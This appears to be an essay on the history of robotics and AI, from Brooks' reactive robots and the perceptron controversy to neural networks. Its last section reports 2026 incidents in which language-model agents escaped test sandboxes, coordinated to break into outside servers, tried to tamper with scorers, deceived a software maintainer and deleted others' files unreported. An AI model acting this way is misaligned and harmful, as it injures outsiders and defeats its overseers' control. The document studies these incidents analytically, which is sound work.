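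Still, the operators had only one rover, so they were understandably cautious and left most of Sojourner's autonomy unused. Sojourner supports Brooks and Flynn's views on small robots and simple control, but it did not test the most radical part of their proposal, letting robots run free, which depended on having enough robots to lose a few. The next two rovers, Spirit and Opportunity, arrived in 2004 and drove much of their first 11 kilometers under their own guidance, using maps of the terrain ahead that they built from stereo images.

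The Roomba also moved from reacting to mapping. iRobot, which Brooks had founded in 1990 with Colin Angle and Helen Greiner, began selling the robot vacuum cleaner in September 2002 for about $200. The first model had no map. It spiraled outward, followed walls, and changed direction when it bumped into something.

Random movement was good enough because the missed area shrinks quickly as the robot keeps sweeping. If the total area swept is *n* times the size of the room, the fraction of the floor missed is roughly e⁻ⁿ, or about 37 percent when *n* is one, 5 percent when it is three and under 1 percent when it is five. Real rooms have corners that are harder to reach, but more sweeping still reduces the missed area in much the same way. A robot with a perfect map needs to cover the floor only once, but in 2002 the sensors and computing for a map would have cost far more than running a cheap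 machine for an extra hour.

In 2015 iRobot released the Roomba 980, which cost about $900, used a camera to build a map, and cleaned in straight rows. Later models kept the map and let the owner send the robot to a particular room. Besides saving time, the map removed a limitation that the first Roomba shared with Tooth, since nobody could tell that Roomba to clean only the kitchen.

Stanley, the third machine, was a Volkswagen that Thrun's team at Stanford had fitted with computers and sensors. The Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, had held a race for driverless vehicles across the Mojave Desert in March 2004, and no vehicle got farther than eight miles. On October 8, 2005, Stanley won the second race, and a $2 million prize, by driving 132 miles in 6 hours and 54 minutes. Four other vehicles finished.

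Five laser scanners on Stanley's roof measured the ground ahead, and the software marked each small square of it as drivable, blocked or unknown. A slight error in the car's estimate of its own tilt could make flat ground look like an obstacle, so the software treated height differences as uncertain evidence and gave them less weight the more time had passed between the two measurements. The engineers tuned the software by having a person drive the car and counting the ground under its wheels as drivable. The range of the lasers limited Stanley to about 25 miles an hour. To go faster, it learned the color of the ground just marked as drivable and used a camera to find ground of that color farther ahead. A planner then chose a path several times a second.

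Each camp could claim part of Stanley's design. Stanley had a central map and a planner, but it also ran about 30 programs in parallel, with no master program to synchronize them. It did no logical reasoning about goals. DARPA supplied the route as a list of GPS points, along with speed limits, two hours before the start.

The race had no traffic, so Stanley drove in a nearly static world, as Shakey had. Brooks had written in 1991 that robots built around a world model never progressed from static surroundings to busy ones. This time they soon did, and in November 2007 six vehicles finished a DARPA race among moving cars on the streets of a disused air base. The early robot builders were therefore right to forecast that static surroundings would be a useful first step, but they badly misjudged the timing and did not expect the methods that succeeded.

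None of the three machines had much agency. People chose Sojourner's destinations and Stanley's route, and the first Roomba only cleaned floors. Robots first became useful outside the laboratory in jobs where people had already decided what they should do, which left them few chances to pursue a goal in a way their owners would object to.

### Each side claims the result

Herbert Simon argued instead that robots like Brooks's had been symbolic all along. In *Situated Action*, Vera and Simon (1993) defined a symbol as a pattern that a system can compare with other patterns and that designates something, such as an object or a movement. They called Brooks's robots "very good examples of orthodox symbol systems" because the robots turn sonar readings into signals that drive their motors.

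Vera and Simon treated Pengi, Agre and Chapman's video-game program, the same way. Agre and Chapman said it used no traditional symbols, because it tracked "the-bee-that-is-chasing-me" instead of naming each bee. Vera and Simon replied that this phrase is a symbol, because otherwise ordinary words like "this" and "she" would not be symbols either.

The point about pronouns is a good one. But such a broad definition of "symbol" covers nearly any working robot, which makes Newell and Simon's claim that intelligence requires symbols empty. One reply from the other side was that processes in a brain or a robot are different in kind from the written symbols people read and manipulate. Müller thought that neither Brooks's robots nor traditional AI really had representations, because the supposed symbols mean something only to the programmers. When careful people agree about what a machine does,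 but some conclude that everything in it is a symbol and others that nothing is, they are disagreeing about what "symbol" means.

Vera and Simon also made testable claims. They doubted that robots without plans would extend to complex problems, and noted that mobile robots at Carnegie Mellon, similar in function to Brooks's, had failed badly when researchers moved them outdoors. They also pointed out that once a chimpanzee has seen where food is hidden, it will go straight there, whatever route it took the first time, which suggests it has a mental map. The later history of robotics mostly supports them on these points.

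The exchange fit a wider pattern. In a 1993 passage quoted in LibreTexts' *Symbols and Situations*, the psychologist Donald Norman observed that scientists promote a new approach by stressing the flaws of the old one, while defenders of the old one play down its difficulties and the novelty of its rival. *Situated cognition*, a philosophical paper on Vera and Simon's argument, traces the debate to old puzzles in philosophy and psychology, but argues that Vera and Simon overlooked a reading of the situated view that might be revolutionary.

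### Why critics had to build something

Philip Agre left AI for the social sciences and later tried to explain why people in the field were so hard to argue with. In a 1997 memoir, he describes a community that counted working programs as results and remembered its history as a series of them. A critic who thought AI misunderstood planning would be told that people would listen once he wrote a better program.

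Agre thought this demand was less fair than it sounds. In AI, he argued, a word like "planning" has a precise meaning inside a program and a very loose one outside it. Anyone who builds a program that works without planning will find colleagues calling it a kind of planner, and so nothing new. Vera and Simon's treatment of Pengi fits his account closely.

Agre also criticized his own work. Pengi viewed its whole world from above and had no body, so it had no real location there and had to work constantly to keep track of whatever mattered on the screen. He concluded that it was not the clear alternative he and Chapman had wanted. He came to think that a clean break with a field's methods is impossible, and that critics do better to study where the field's systems get stuck and why. *Making AI Philosophical Again* (Masis, 2025) revives this proposal, which Agre called a critical technical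 practice.

The demand still has some merit. It forced Brooks to build Cog, and Cog's shortcomings were more informative than another paper would have been. But it favors criticisms that someone can already demonstrate. A warning about machines that do not exist yet can't meet the demand, however well reasoned.

Military funding influenced which problems people worked on, but it went to both sides of the dispute. The cover sheet of Brooks and Flynn's memo names the Pentagon's Advanced Research Projects Agency as the controlling office, and Vera and Simon thank the same agency under its later name, DARPA. The agency had also paid for Shakey. Agre, whose fellowship came from a foundation that supported military research, recalled that students had great freedom and that he spent part of his time reading philosophy. He thought the Pengi paper became popular partly because the military was then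 becoming interested in autonomous battlefield robots, but he could not tell whether that interest had also influenced the work itself.

Journals played a limited role in settling the dispute. According to Agre, the leading laboratories relied on internal reports and conferences and put little emphasis on journal articles. By the time Brooks's *Intelligence without Representation* and Kirsh's reply were published, the three-layer systems already existed. Companies had even less reason to care about the argument. iRobot sold a robot without a map while that was the cheaper way to clean a floor, and added a map when it became worth the price.

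### Three veterans in 2001

In autumn 2001, *IEEE Intelligent Systems* asked several researchers what robots still lacked. The collection opens with Dario's *Who Wants a Nosy Butler?* (2001) and includes short statements by Brooks, the German automated-reasoning specialist Bernhard Nebel, and Nils Nilsson, who had worked on Shakey.

Nilsson accepted that perception would trigger many of a robot's actions automatically, but he wanted robots that could also use a statement like "deliveries are not to be made to rooms on the second floor on Tuesdays". He thought the choice of notation mattered little, since most of the efficient ones were variants of logic, and he praised work that put logical reasoning on top of reactive layers.

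Nebel explained why so few robots used such methods. Researchers had been busy with basics like navigation, their robots could do so few things that there was little to plan, and planners were too slow. He thought all three obstacles were going away. His team's soccer robots had over a dozen kinds of action to choose from, and planners that had failed on 10-step plans five years earlier could now easily produce 100-step plans.

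Brooks, by then also chairman of iRobot, listed the building of indoor maps among the field's successes and called it "routine". He did not argue against representation. He thought the main obstacle was vision, though he wrote that some people might think it was how to organize a robot's higher-level control, which had been much of the original dispute. No robot could reliably tell a cell phone from a wallet, and without that ability none could understand its surroundings well enough for complex tasks. Object recognition might require a body that interacts with the world, or it "might turn out to be solvable passively".

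Dario instead questioned whether people want autonomous robots. His group had found that people accepted personal robots less readily when the robots acted on their own, especially for everyday tasks at home. If that is typical, builders of household robots had a commercial reason to limit agency, regardless of what was technically possible.

By this point the parties agreed on a good deal, and it is easier to separate what they had been arguing about.

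| Disagreement | Facts or words? | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Can a robot act in busy surroundings if it must finish each plan before it moves? | Facts | No, at the speeds planners could reach |
| Does a planner add much to a reactive robot? | Facts | Yes, chiefly because people can then give it new tasks |
| Can a robot keep a useful map of an ordinary building? | Facts | Yes, once the map allowed for error |
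| Are Brooks's robots symbol systems? | Words | It depends on what counts as a symbol |
| Did Pengi plan? | Mostly words | It did not look ahead, but "planning" can be stretched to cover what it did |
| Will reasoning grow out of sensing and acting if researchers keep adding layers? | Facts | Undecided, because most researchers stopped trying |

The last disagreement matters most for forecasting, because Brooks's expectation that capable agents would begin as robots depended on his being right about it. The hybrids did not settle it. Their designers wrote the planner separately and installed it, which showed that a robot's reasoning need not develop from its reflexes, but not where reasoning much broader than Alfred's would come from.

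## Neural networks: the approach outside the dispute

Artificial neural networks, which neither Brooks nor his symbolic opponents were defending, eventually produced reasoning much broader than Alfred's. They had already been through their own dispute, which ended in the late 1960s in what looked like defeat. One of the groups that gave up on neural networks went on to build Shakey.

A neural network consists of many simple units that send numbers to one another over weighted connections. Engineers train it by adjusting the weights until its answers improve, instead of writing rules for it. Frank Rosenblatt, a psychologist at Cornell, made the idea famous in 1958 with the *perceptron*, which the US Navy paid for. *Historical Sociology of Neural Network Research* (Olazaran, 1991) describes Rosenblatt's Mark I machine, which had a 20-by-20 grid of inputs, 512 "association units" and 8 output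 units. Fixed wires connected each association unit to at most 40 points of the grid. Only the weights between the association units and the outputs could change.

When an output was wrong, the machine shifted its weights to reduce the error. Rosenblatt's group proved that, after a finite number of corrections, this procedure will find weights that give the right answer for every example, but only if such weights exist.

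### Four inequalities

A single unit with two inputs, *x*₁ and *x*₂, each 0 or 1, has weights *w*₁ and *w*₂ and a threshold θ. It outputs 1 when *w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂ > θ and 0 otherwise. With both weights at 1 and the threshold at 1.5, it computes "and". To compute *exclusive-or*, it must output 1 when exactly one input is 1 and 0 otherwise, which places four conditions on the weights and threshold.

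| *x*₁ | *x*₂ | Required output | Condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 ≤ θ |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | *w*₁ > θ |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | *w*₂ > θ |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | *w*₁ + *w*₂ ≤ θ |

Adding the second and third conditions gives *w*₁ + *w*₂ > 2θ. The first condition requires that θ not be negative, so 2θ is at least θ, and *w*₁ + *w*₂ > θ. This contradicts the fourth condition. No weights satisfy all four conditions, so training cannot find any.

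Adding a *hidden* unit between the inputs and the output solves the problem. The hidden unit fires only when both inputs are on, and its connection to the output has a weight of −2. The output unit keeps its weights of 1 for the inputs and gets a threshold of 0.5. Its total is now 0 when neither input is on, 1 when exactly one is, and 1 + 1 − 2 = 0 when both are.

Neural-network researchers knew about this remedy by the early 1960s, but they did not know how to train the hidden units. When the final answer is wrong, it is easy to see how the last layer of weights should change, but much harder to see which hidden unit caused the error.

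### What Minsky and Papert proved

Rosenblatt's machine could compute exclusive-or for two points of its grid if some association unit was connected to both. Many retellings nevertheless have Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert of MIT finishing off neural networks by proving that the networks could not compute it. In *Perceptrons*, Minsky and Papert (1969) instead asked how many points a single association unit must be connected to as the picture gets larger. They called the largest such number the perceptron's *order*.

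For some tasks the order stays small. Units that each check three points are enough to tell whether a figure is convex, because a figure has a dent or a hole only if some point outside it lies on the line between two points inside it. *Parity*, whether the number of black squares is odd or even, is the worst case because at least one unit must depend on the entire picture, which defeats the purpose of combining many small local observations.

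Their simplest proof about *connectedness*, whether a figure is in one piece, resembles the table above. Suppose each association unit takes input from only a small region, and take a long figure that is in two pieces. Redrawing either end joins the pieces, but redrawing both ends separates them again. No unit takes input from both ends, so each change adds a fixed amount to the perceptron's total. To classify the joined figures correctly, either amount alone must lift the total over the threshold. Both together lift it further, so the perceptron wrongly classifies the separated figure as connected.

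Minsky and Papert also objected to how people used the convergence theorem. A machine that tried every possible setting would also find the right one eventually, so the important question is how long learning takes. For some patterns, that time grew faster than exponentially with the size of the picture.

Minsky and Papert had no theorem about networks with more layers, only an "intuitive judgement that the extension is sterile", though they allowed that someone might discover a good learning method. They reported that existing machines worked well on very simple problems but deteriorated quickly on harder ones, and that making them larger or running them longer seldom helped. This was a reasonable description of the machines of the 1960s, but researchers now expect nearly the opposite from scaling.

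Rosenblatt's colleague David Block replied in 1970 that people can't see parity or connectedness either. Nobody can tell at a glance whether a newspaper photograph has an odd number of dots, and the cover of *Perceptrons* shows two patterns, one connected and one not, that are nearly impossible to tell apart by eye. This is a good defense of the perceptron as a model of human vision, but not much use to someone who needs a machine to do the task. Block's better point was that Minsky and Papert had treated a first step, the single trainable layer, as the finished design.

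### How the approach came to look finished

Olazaran, a sociologist who interviewed many of the participants, found that the field was in trouble well before the book appeared. Bernard Widrow's group at Stanford could not train networks with several layers and had moved on to signal processing, where its methods worked. At the Stanford Research Institute, money for a neural-network machine called Minos ran out in 1966. Charles Rosen and his colleagues there chose a project closer to mainstream AI, a mobile robot called Shakey. Rosen recalled that it took a year and a half to two years to sell the Pentagon's research agency on the robot, partly because some of the people he had to persuade disliked perceptrons.

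Rosenblatt continued his work on a small budget. Marvin Denicoff of the Office of Naval Research remembered that his office could offer about $40,000 or $50,000 when the Pentagon agency was giving symbolic AI hundreds of thousands or millions. When he died in a boating accident in 1971, Rosenblatt was working on a perceptron that would see, hear and speak.

Olazaran argues that the dispute ended because one side had more allies and money, and that Minsky and Papert's case was not intrinsically stronger than the reply. He has a point about larger networks, since neither side had more than an intuition or a hope about them. But his own evidence shows that nobody could train those networks after years of trying. That could have discouraged a funding officer in 1966 who had no ties to the symbolic camp. People then mistakenly treated theorems about one trainable layer as a verdict on neural networks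 in general. Papert later admitted that AI researchers had used his and Minsky's book this way, though by then the networks were succeeding and he had reason to distance himself from the verdict.

Olazaran points out that Newell and Simon, in their 1976 lecture, offered the absence of specific competing hypotheses as a main support for the idea that intelligence requires symbols. That absence was weak evidence, because the field had recently stopped funding one competitor, neural networks.

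### 1986, 2012 and 2017

In 1986 David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams popularized *backpropagation*, a way of training hidden units that others had worked out earlier in various forms. It depends on replacing the abrupt threshold with a smooth curve, so that a slight change in any weight slightly changes the output. If *E* measures the network's error, calculus then gives the effect of each weight on it, working backward from the output layer by layer, and each weight changes by

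Δ*w* = −η ∂*E*/∂*w*

where η is a small step size. With an abrupt threshold this fails, because a small change in a weight usually changes nothing at all. Backpropagation comes with no general guarantee of finding the right weights. Minsky and Papert had wondered whether someone would discover a convergence theorem for networks of several layers, and the method turned out to be useful without one.

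Networks of this kind were soon reading handwriting, but in many areas other methods did as well or better. In 2012 Hinton and two of his students, Alex Krizhevsky and Ilya Sutskever, entered a large network in an annual contest to recognize the contents of photographs. They trained it on 1.2 million labeled photographs, using two graphics chips of a type sold for video games. Its five best guesses left out the right label about 15 percent of the time, compared with about 26 percent for the runner-up.

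The third step was the *transformer*, which researchers at Google introduced in 2017. Earlier networks for language mostly read one word at a time, so each step had to wait for the last. In a transformer, each word draws directly on the other words in the passage, with weights that the network calculates from the words themselves. Training can therefore process a whole passage at once, which suits chips that do many calculations in parallel. If the task is to predict the next word, the text supplies the right answers, so nobody has to label anything. Large language models came from combining transformers with next-word prediction, and developers later let them issue commands and read the results. As Brooks noted in 2026, the units in these networks are still essentially the threshold devices that researchers had developed by 1960.

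### Neither side's candidate

In *Intelligence without Representation*, Brooks stated that his approach was not *connectionism*, the usual name for neural-network research in the 1980s. Connectionists densely connected uniform units and hoped that representations would form in them, whereas Brooks sparsely connected state machines that were each different and expected no representations. He added that no connectionist had yet controlled a real robot in a real environment. He and Stein later ruled out neural networks for Cog too.

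In 1988 Fodor and Pylyshyn, on the symbolic side, attacked connectionism directly in *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture*. They argued from what they called *systematicity*. Anyone who can think that John loves Mary can also think that Mary loves John. If thoughts are built from parts, like sentences, this is no surprise, because the same parts can be rearranged. But an engineer can just as easily wire a network that handles the first thought and not the second, so connectionism does not explain why minds always handle both. If connectionists respond by giving the network thoughts with rearrangeable parts, they have only described how a brain might run a symbol system. Fodor and Pylyshyn thought the matter had been "substantially put to rest about thirty years ago".

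Chater and Oaksford (1990), in *Autonomy, implementation and cognitive architecture*, replied that many connectionists were already trying to represent structure in networks, so structure could not be the main disagreement. Others built models to meet the challenge, but according to *On being systematically connectionist* (1994), it was generally unclear whether these models met it.

Today's language models handle both sentences about John and Mary easily, so the argument looks like a bad guide to what engineers could build. But Fodor and Pylyshyn were writing about human minds and never forecast that networks would be useless. Their defenders can say that the models learned systematicity from the writing of systematic people, or that they run something like a symbol system internally. The second reply stretches the word "symbol" much as Vera and Simon did when they applied it to Brooks's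 robots.

A neural network was already steering a van in 1988, so it is too strong to say that both camps simply missed the eventual winner. *ALVINN* (Pomerleau, 1988) described a small backpropagation network that took images from a camera and a laser range-finder and produced a steering direction. The network learned from 1,200 artificial pictures of roads, shown 30 to 40 times each, and then drove a converted van at up to 3.5 miles an hour along a 400-meter path through woods. A later version learned by watching a human driver and reached 20 miles an hour. Brooks's remark about connectionists and robots was true when he finished his paper in 1987, but out of date by the time the journal printed it.

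ALVINN used neither a list of statements about the road nor layers of hand-built reflexes. Pomerleau found that the network formed quite different internal representations depending on the roads it trained on. Connectionists, unlike Brooks, had hoped for this.

Behavior-based roboticists were also working on learning from reward. Maes and Brooks's six-legged robot learned to walk from a signal that it had fallen, and in the early 1990s Jon Connell, the programmer of Herbert, worked with Sridhar Mahadevan at IBM on a robot that learned to push boxes from rewards. These robots learned when to use a few behaviors, or how to perform one. ALVINN learned to follow a road and could not be asked to do anything else. So roboticists had the main ingredients and used them for steering and walking, and hardly anyone in the dispute treated them as a rival account of how a machine might come to reason.

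Neural networks were not obscure at the time. In about 1988, Pennisi reported in *Neural Nets Are Sparking Heated Debates Among Their Enthusiasts* that institutions such as Caltech were turning students away from courses on neural networks and that industry was spending millions of dollars on them. But Brooks and his opponents did not include them among the approaches they were arguing over.

### The option that is not on the list

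Turing had offered an even shorter list in 1950. By Brooks's account, Turing proposed two routes to a thinking machine: program it for abstract activities like chess, or give it the best sense organs money could buy and then teach it English. Brooks complained that AI had taken the first route and almost entirely ignored the second. Language models learned English without the sense organs, so they followed neither route.

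Someone can judge the options under debate well and still miss the one that matters. In 1991 Brooks correctly wrote that faster computers alone would not bring chess-style search close to success at the board game Go. The program that beat a leading professional in 2016 used neural networks to guide its search. In January 2018 he forecast that the next big thing in AI would arrive no earlier than 2023 and that someone had already written the key paper. Both predictions held up, and the key paper, which introduced the transformer, was then about six months old. But he admits he had no idea the next big thing would be language models.

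A forecaster can also mistake a shortage of equipment for a flaw in the idea. Marshall Yovits, who had funded Rosenblatt at the Office of Naval Research, thought that a larger perceptron would have been pointless in the 1960s, before manufacturers could put many thousands of components on a chip. A computer engineer commenting on the essay *The Perceptron Controversy* argues similarly that neural networks 20 years earlier would have needed an unaffordable amount of silicon. The 1.2 million labeled photographs did not exist either, nor did the huge stock of digital text that language models learn from.

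Brooks had made this kind of argument himself. He wrote that vacuum tubes partly limited the small goal-seeking robots Grey Walter built around 1950, and he warned that researchers turn the limits of their computers into principles. He applied this warning to symbolic AI, but it applied equally well to connectionism, because the computers of his day were far too small for it.

An obvious objection is that all this is hindsight. Neural networks are famous because they came back, and most neglected approaches never do. Denicoff said he had lost count of the researchers who told him they needed only one more year or one more million dollars. Analog computers declined at about the same time as perceptrons, and when neural networks returned, they ran on digital chips. Rosenblatt himself spent part of the 1960s trying to transfer memories from one rat to another, and that idea has produced nothing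 comparable. A funder who backed every abandoned approach because neural networks came back would waste nearly all the money.

Still, two questions could have separated some of these cases in 1970: whether the proof against an approach covered its larger versions, and whether what the approach lacked was likely to become cheap anyway because other people wanted it. Minsky and Papert's theorems did not cover networks with several trainable layers, and the computer industry was working to make calculation cheaper. Memory transfer lacked a result that other laboratories could reliably repeat, which better chips would not provide.

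These questions could narrow the list of approaches but not settle on one. Symbolic AI would also have passed, since nobody had proved that planners must fail on large problems, and planners too stood to gain from faster computers. A careful forecaster in 1991 should therefore have given some probability to approaches that neither Brooks nor his critics were defending, but could not have said how much. A forecaster who wanted warning of the first broadly capable machines would have had some reason to watch researchers working on speech and handwriting recognition, as well as those building robots.

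## Language-model agents that broke into outside systems in 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic each disclosed that AI agents had broken into the computers of outside organizations. The agents were large language models, which had no bodies and had begun as programs that predict text. Brooks had dismissed this kind of system in 1990.

### From predicting text to running commands

Developers begin with *pretraining*, in which a transformer learns to predict the next word in a huge collection of text. If the model gives probability *p* to the word that comes next, its error is −log₂ *p*, so the error is 1 when *p* is 1/2 and 2 when *p* is 1/4. Training lowers the average error, and to predict well the model has to learn a great deal about what the text describes, including how people use a computer's command line.

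A pretrained model does not yet act on anything. Its training text is fixed, so a wrong prediction does not change what comes next. If someone asks it to continue a command-line session, it writes a plausible command and then makes up a plausible result.

Developers then use *reinforcement learning* on tasks whose results a program can check. The model tries each task several times, and training makes the choices in its better attempts more likely. In a common version, attempt *i* counts in proportion to

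*A*ᵢ = *R*ᵢ − *R̄*

where *R*ᵢ is its reward and *R̄* is the average for the group. Suppose the model tries eight times to repair a program and earns 1 if the program then passes its tests and 0 otherwise. If two attempts pass, the average is 0.25. Training strengthens the choices in those two with a weight of 0.75 and weakens the choices in the other six with a weight of −0.25. If one of the two passed only because the model had altered the tests, it still gets the full 0.75, since the checker sees only the result. Researchers call this *reward hacking*.

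The last ingredient is a loop. The model writes a command, ordinary software runs it and adds the real output to the text, and the model reads that output before writing its next command. Between commands, the model usually writes some reasoning, called its *chain of thought*. The loop makes the system situated, because the output depends on the actual state of a computer, which the model's earlier commands may have changed. Pretraining supplies most of the knowledge and reinforcement learning supplies much of the persistence, but without the loop the model would still make up the results of its commands.

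Developers also run the loop during reinforcement learning, on isolated virtual computers called *sandboxes*. An agent can therefore misbehave during training, as happened at OpenAI.

### OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face

In May, agents in OpenAI's training runs began leaving notes for one another on a shared internal service and found a way to reach the internet through it. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) explains that the company had meant to keep many of these agents offline and isolated from one another. One team noticed some of this activity in late May, but the people who handled an outage of the service in early July did not understand what it meant. They rebuilt the service, which happened to erase the notes, and the company resumed its hacking tests.

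The main test was ExploitGym, in which an agent must exploit a software flaw to retrieve a secret string called a *flag*. It has 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved. By July 8, stuck agents had set up a new message board, and 93 percent of the tasks they discussed there were among those 198. Over the following days, agents broke into dozens of servers at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, and obtained a limited amount of private data. Agents also gained full control of one of OpenAI's research clusters. OpenAI's security alarm went off on July 19, three days after Hugging Face publicly reported the break-in.

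The agents were partly looking for answers to the test, as early reports said, but most of them already had answers. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) summarizes what outside investigators from METR and Redwood Research found in the agents' messages and reasoning. Within four hours, the agents had worked out a general way to produce flags without solving the tasks. However, the published description of ExploitGym said that a flag counts only if the agent obtained it through the intended flaw, and the agents worried that the automatic scorer would fail them. The most common reason they gave for joining the attack on Hugging Face was to learn how the scorer worked so that they could trick it or tamper with it.

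The agents had misjudged the scorer. OpenAI's version did not check how an agent had obtained its flag, so the attack could not have improved their scores.

About 1,200 agents used the message board and 700 joined the attack. They divided up the work, and some ended their own runs to show the others how the scorer would respond. OpenAI found that some agents had stopped reasoning about their own tasks and were gaining access and collecting passwords for the group. One described itself as having "diverged into swarm/auxiliary". Another wrote that it should not harm real infrastructure and paused, then went ahead when a different agent posted "GO" and a deadline. Others refused to take part, and a few sabotaged the transfer of private data.

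The outside investigators saw about 1,300 transcripts, nearly all from one week. Their agreement with OpenAI excluded the extent of the security breach and the quality of the company's safeguards, so readers depend mainly on the companies involved for information about both.

### Anthropic's open connection

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to search its own records. According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), the company reviewed 141,006 test runs and found six in which its Claude models had gained unauthorized access to outside systems. These systems belonged to three organizations. In each of the six runs, the model had to break into a fictional target and retrieve a flag. The model was told that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error at an outside testing company had left the connection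 open. Unlike OpenAI's agents, these models therefore did not have to break out of their test environment to reach outside systems.

The three models reacted differently to signs that their targets were real. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a company with the same name as its fictional target, and in all four runs it carried on after recognizing that the company's system was real. An internal research model broke into an unrelated company's application but stopped when it eventually concluded that the application was real. Claude Mythos 5 published harmful software that 15 outside computers ran, then used credentials from one of them to enter a security company's systems. It had written early on that doing this on the real internet would be "NOT okay", but it talked itself into treating the internet as part of the exercise.

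In July, Anthropic considered these incidents closer to an operational failure than to an alignment failure, meaning a fault in the models' dispositions. It retracted much of that assessment in September. By then, it had found a fourth incident, from January, and had widened its search to 481 million transcripts (Anthropic, 2026). It now also blamed the models' recklessness and what it called biased reasoning, a tendency to interpret evidence in whatever way allowed the task to continue. It added that it should not have inferred what Claude believed from what Claude wrote.

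Anthropic's experiments on Mythos 5 are the best available evidence about why an agent behaved this way. Researchers showed fresh copies of the model the output of each command from the incident, one at a time, and the copies judged 79 percent of the outputs to come from real systems. During the incident, the model clearly said that the outputs came from real systems about 1 percent of the time. The comparison is imperfect because the copies did not see the earlier context, which included a statement that there was no internet access. That statement gave the original model some reason to suspect a simulation.

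Another experiment avoids this problem. The researchers reran Mythos 5 from the point where it was about to commit to its plan, adding signs that the internet was real. The model wrote that its target might be real more often, rising from about 11 percent to 88 percent of reruns, but it went ahead about 45 percent of the time either way. Only a flat statement that the system was on the public internet stopped it from taking the original route, and it still looked for a simulated alternative in 22 percent of those reruns. The model's stated belief in a simulation therefore cannot fully explain its behavior, because weakening that belief hardly changed how often it went ahead.

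Reminders also wore off quickly. Mythos 5 stopped 90 percent of the time when a reminder of the task's limits was the last thing it had read, but only 40 percent of the time three turns after reading it. This suggests that an agent's own recent activity can outweigh its instructions, which is bad in a system that works for many hours without supervision. These runs lasted about 10 to 34 hours.

### The British tests

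The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, found similar conduct in agents that had not been misinformed about the internet. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) covers 122 attempts by seven models to break into simulated networks in late July. AISI had given the models internet access so that they could download tools, and had switched off the filters that normally block hacking.

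In 10 of the 122 runs, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions directed at real people and organizations. Mythos 5 took 17 of them, in nine of its 43 runs, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, in one of its 35. Most of the actions belonged to one long effort by a single agent, so there were fewer separate events than actions. That agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and invented several people to pressure the project's maintainer into accepting it. The maintainer refused, and AISI found no real-world harm. Nobody had told the agent to deceive anyone, and AISI concluded that the deception was a by-product of the task.

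In a number of runs, the agents had some excuse because a faulty prompt led them to think that no permitted solution existed. In its own account of these tests, OpenAI (2026) adds that the prompt listed which networks were in bounds but did not specify how the agents could use the internet. However, AISI reports that in some runs the agent behaved this way even though it had what it needed to solve the task as intended. An impossible task may make this conduct more likely, but does not seem necessary for it.

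The tests also show that a single rate means little without details of how it was measured. Anthropic found break-ins in 6 of 141,006 runs, about one in 23,500, while AISI found unsanctioned actions in about one run in 12. AISI also counted lesser offenses, and it ran a much harder test with open internet access. Anthropic's total included every run in which Claude could have reached the internet, even if the task gave it no reason to try.

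### Cheating on ordinary work

Agents overstep even when no one has set them a hacking task, which makes the danger harder to contain. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the security company launched in December 2026, measures how often agents cheat on everyday jobs. It covers 20 models. Faisal (2026) reports in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* that the test uses 25 scenarios in 11 software environments and repeats each variant five times. A model's score is the share of runs in which it cheated, averaged over the scenarios. Cheating includes tampering with the scorer, crossing a boundary, and reaching a goal in a way that defeats its purpose.

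One of the scenarios is nearly the same as Weld and Etzioni's 1994 disk-space example. Someone asked an agent to free up space in a shared file store. The agent deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using and did not report the deletion.

OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8 percent of runs, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 in 4.1 percent and Google's Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0 percent, while another Google model, Gemini 3.8 Flash, cheated in 62.8 percent. The large gap between Google's two models suggests that building agents out of language models does not make cheating unavoidable. The scores do not measure harm, though, because a run counts as cheating whether the agent took a trivial shortcut or deleted someone's work.

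Hacking tasks seem to bring out more cheating. *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026) reports that in a study of 22 models on 23 such tasks, 37.1 percent of passing results involved cheating. The strictest warnings cut the models' tendency to cheat from 33.0 to 8.5 percent, but a warning increased it in four models. In July, *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* had reported that every model AISI tested tried to cheat at least some of the time. AISI saw no clear trend with capability and thought the details of training mattered a good deal.

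If cheating and capability are largely separate, a forecaster has to track both. GPT-6.2 Astra has the lowest cheating rate in Gray Swan's test but is also an extremely capable hacker. AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) describes a simulated company network whose designers had not deliberately included a way to break in. EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026) reports that the model succeeded in all 12 attempts, while GPT-5.6 Sol, which took part in the July attack on Hugging Face, failed every time. An agent that rarely oversteps can still be the most dangerous one available if it can do far more when it does. A cheating rate of 0.8 percent would also mean 8,000 cases in a million tasks if it held outside the test.

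### How dangerous, and whose goal?

These agents clearly had agency. They pursued goals over hundreds of steps and changed course when something failed. They also acted against the wishes of the people responsible for them and harmed outsiders. It is less clear that they could do serious harm, because the known damage was modest. The agents at Hugging Face took some private data, and Opus 4.7 got into a database with several hundred rows of a real company's records. But dangerous agency requires only the ability to do serious harm, which agents have when they control a company's servers.

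A defender of the models can point out that the companies had asked them to hack and had removed protections that customers' agents normally have. OpenAI later found that the tendency to attack infrastructure could fall more than a hundredfold when it restored the instructions and software of its ordinary product. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* argues that the real problem is poor control over the places where companies deliberately loosen the restraints, which would make the incidents better evidence about testing than about agents.

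That is a good argument about how likely such incidents are in ordinary use, but it is less convincing as an account of what the agents did. A company that hires someone to break into its test network has not given permission to break into its neighbor's. At least one agent at OpenAI made this distinction when it wrote that the attack on Hugging Face was "arguably unauthorized" but might still yield a solution. The defense works better for Opus 4.7, which assumed that a company with the right name was a permitted target. That model went ahead much less often when Anthropic added hints that nobody had authorized the attack.

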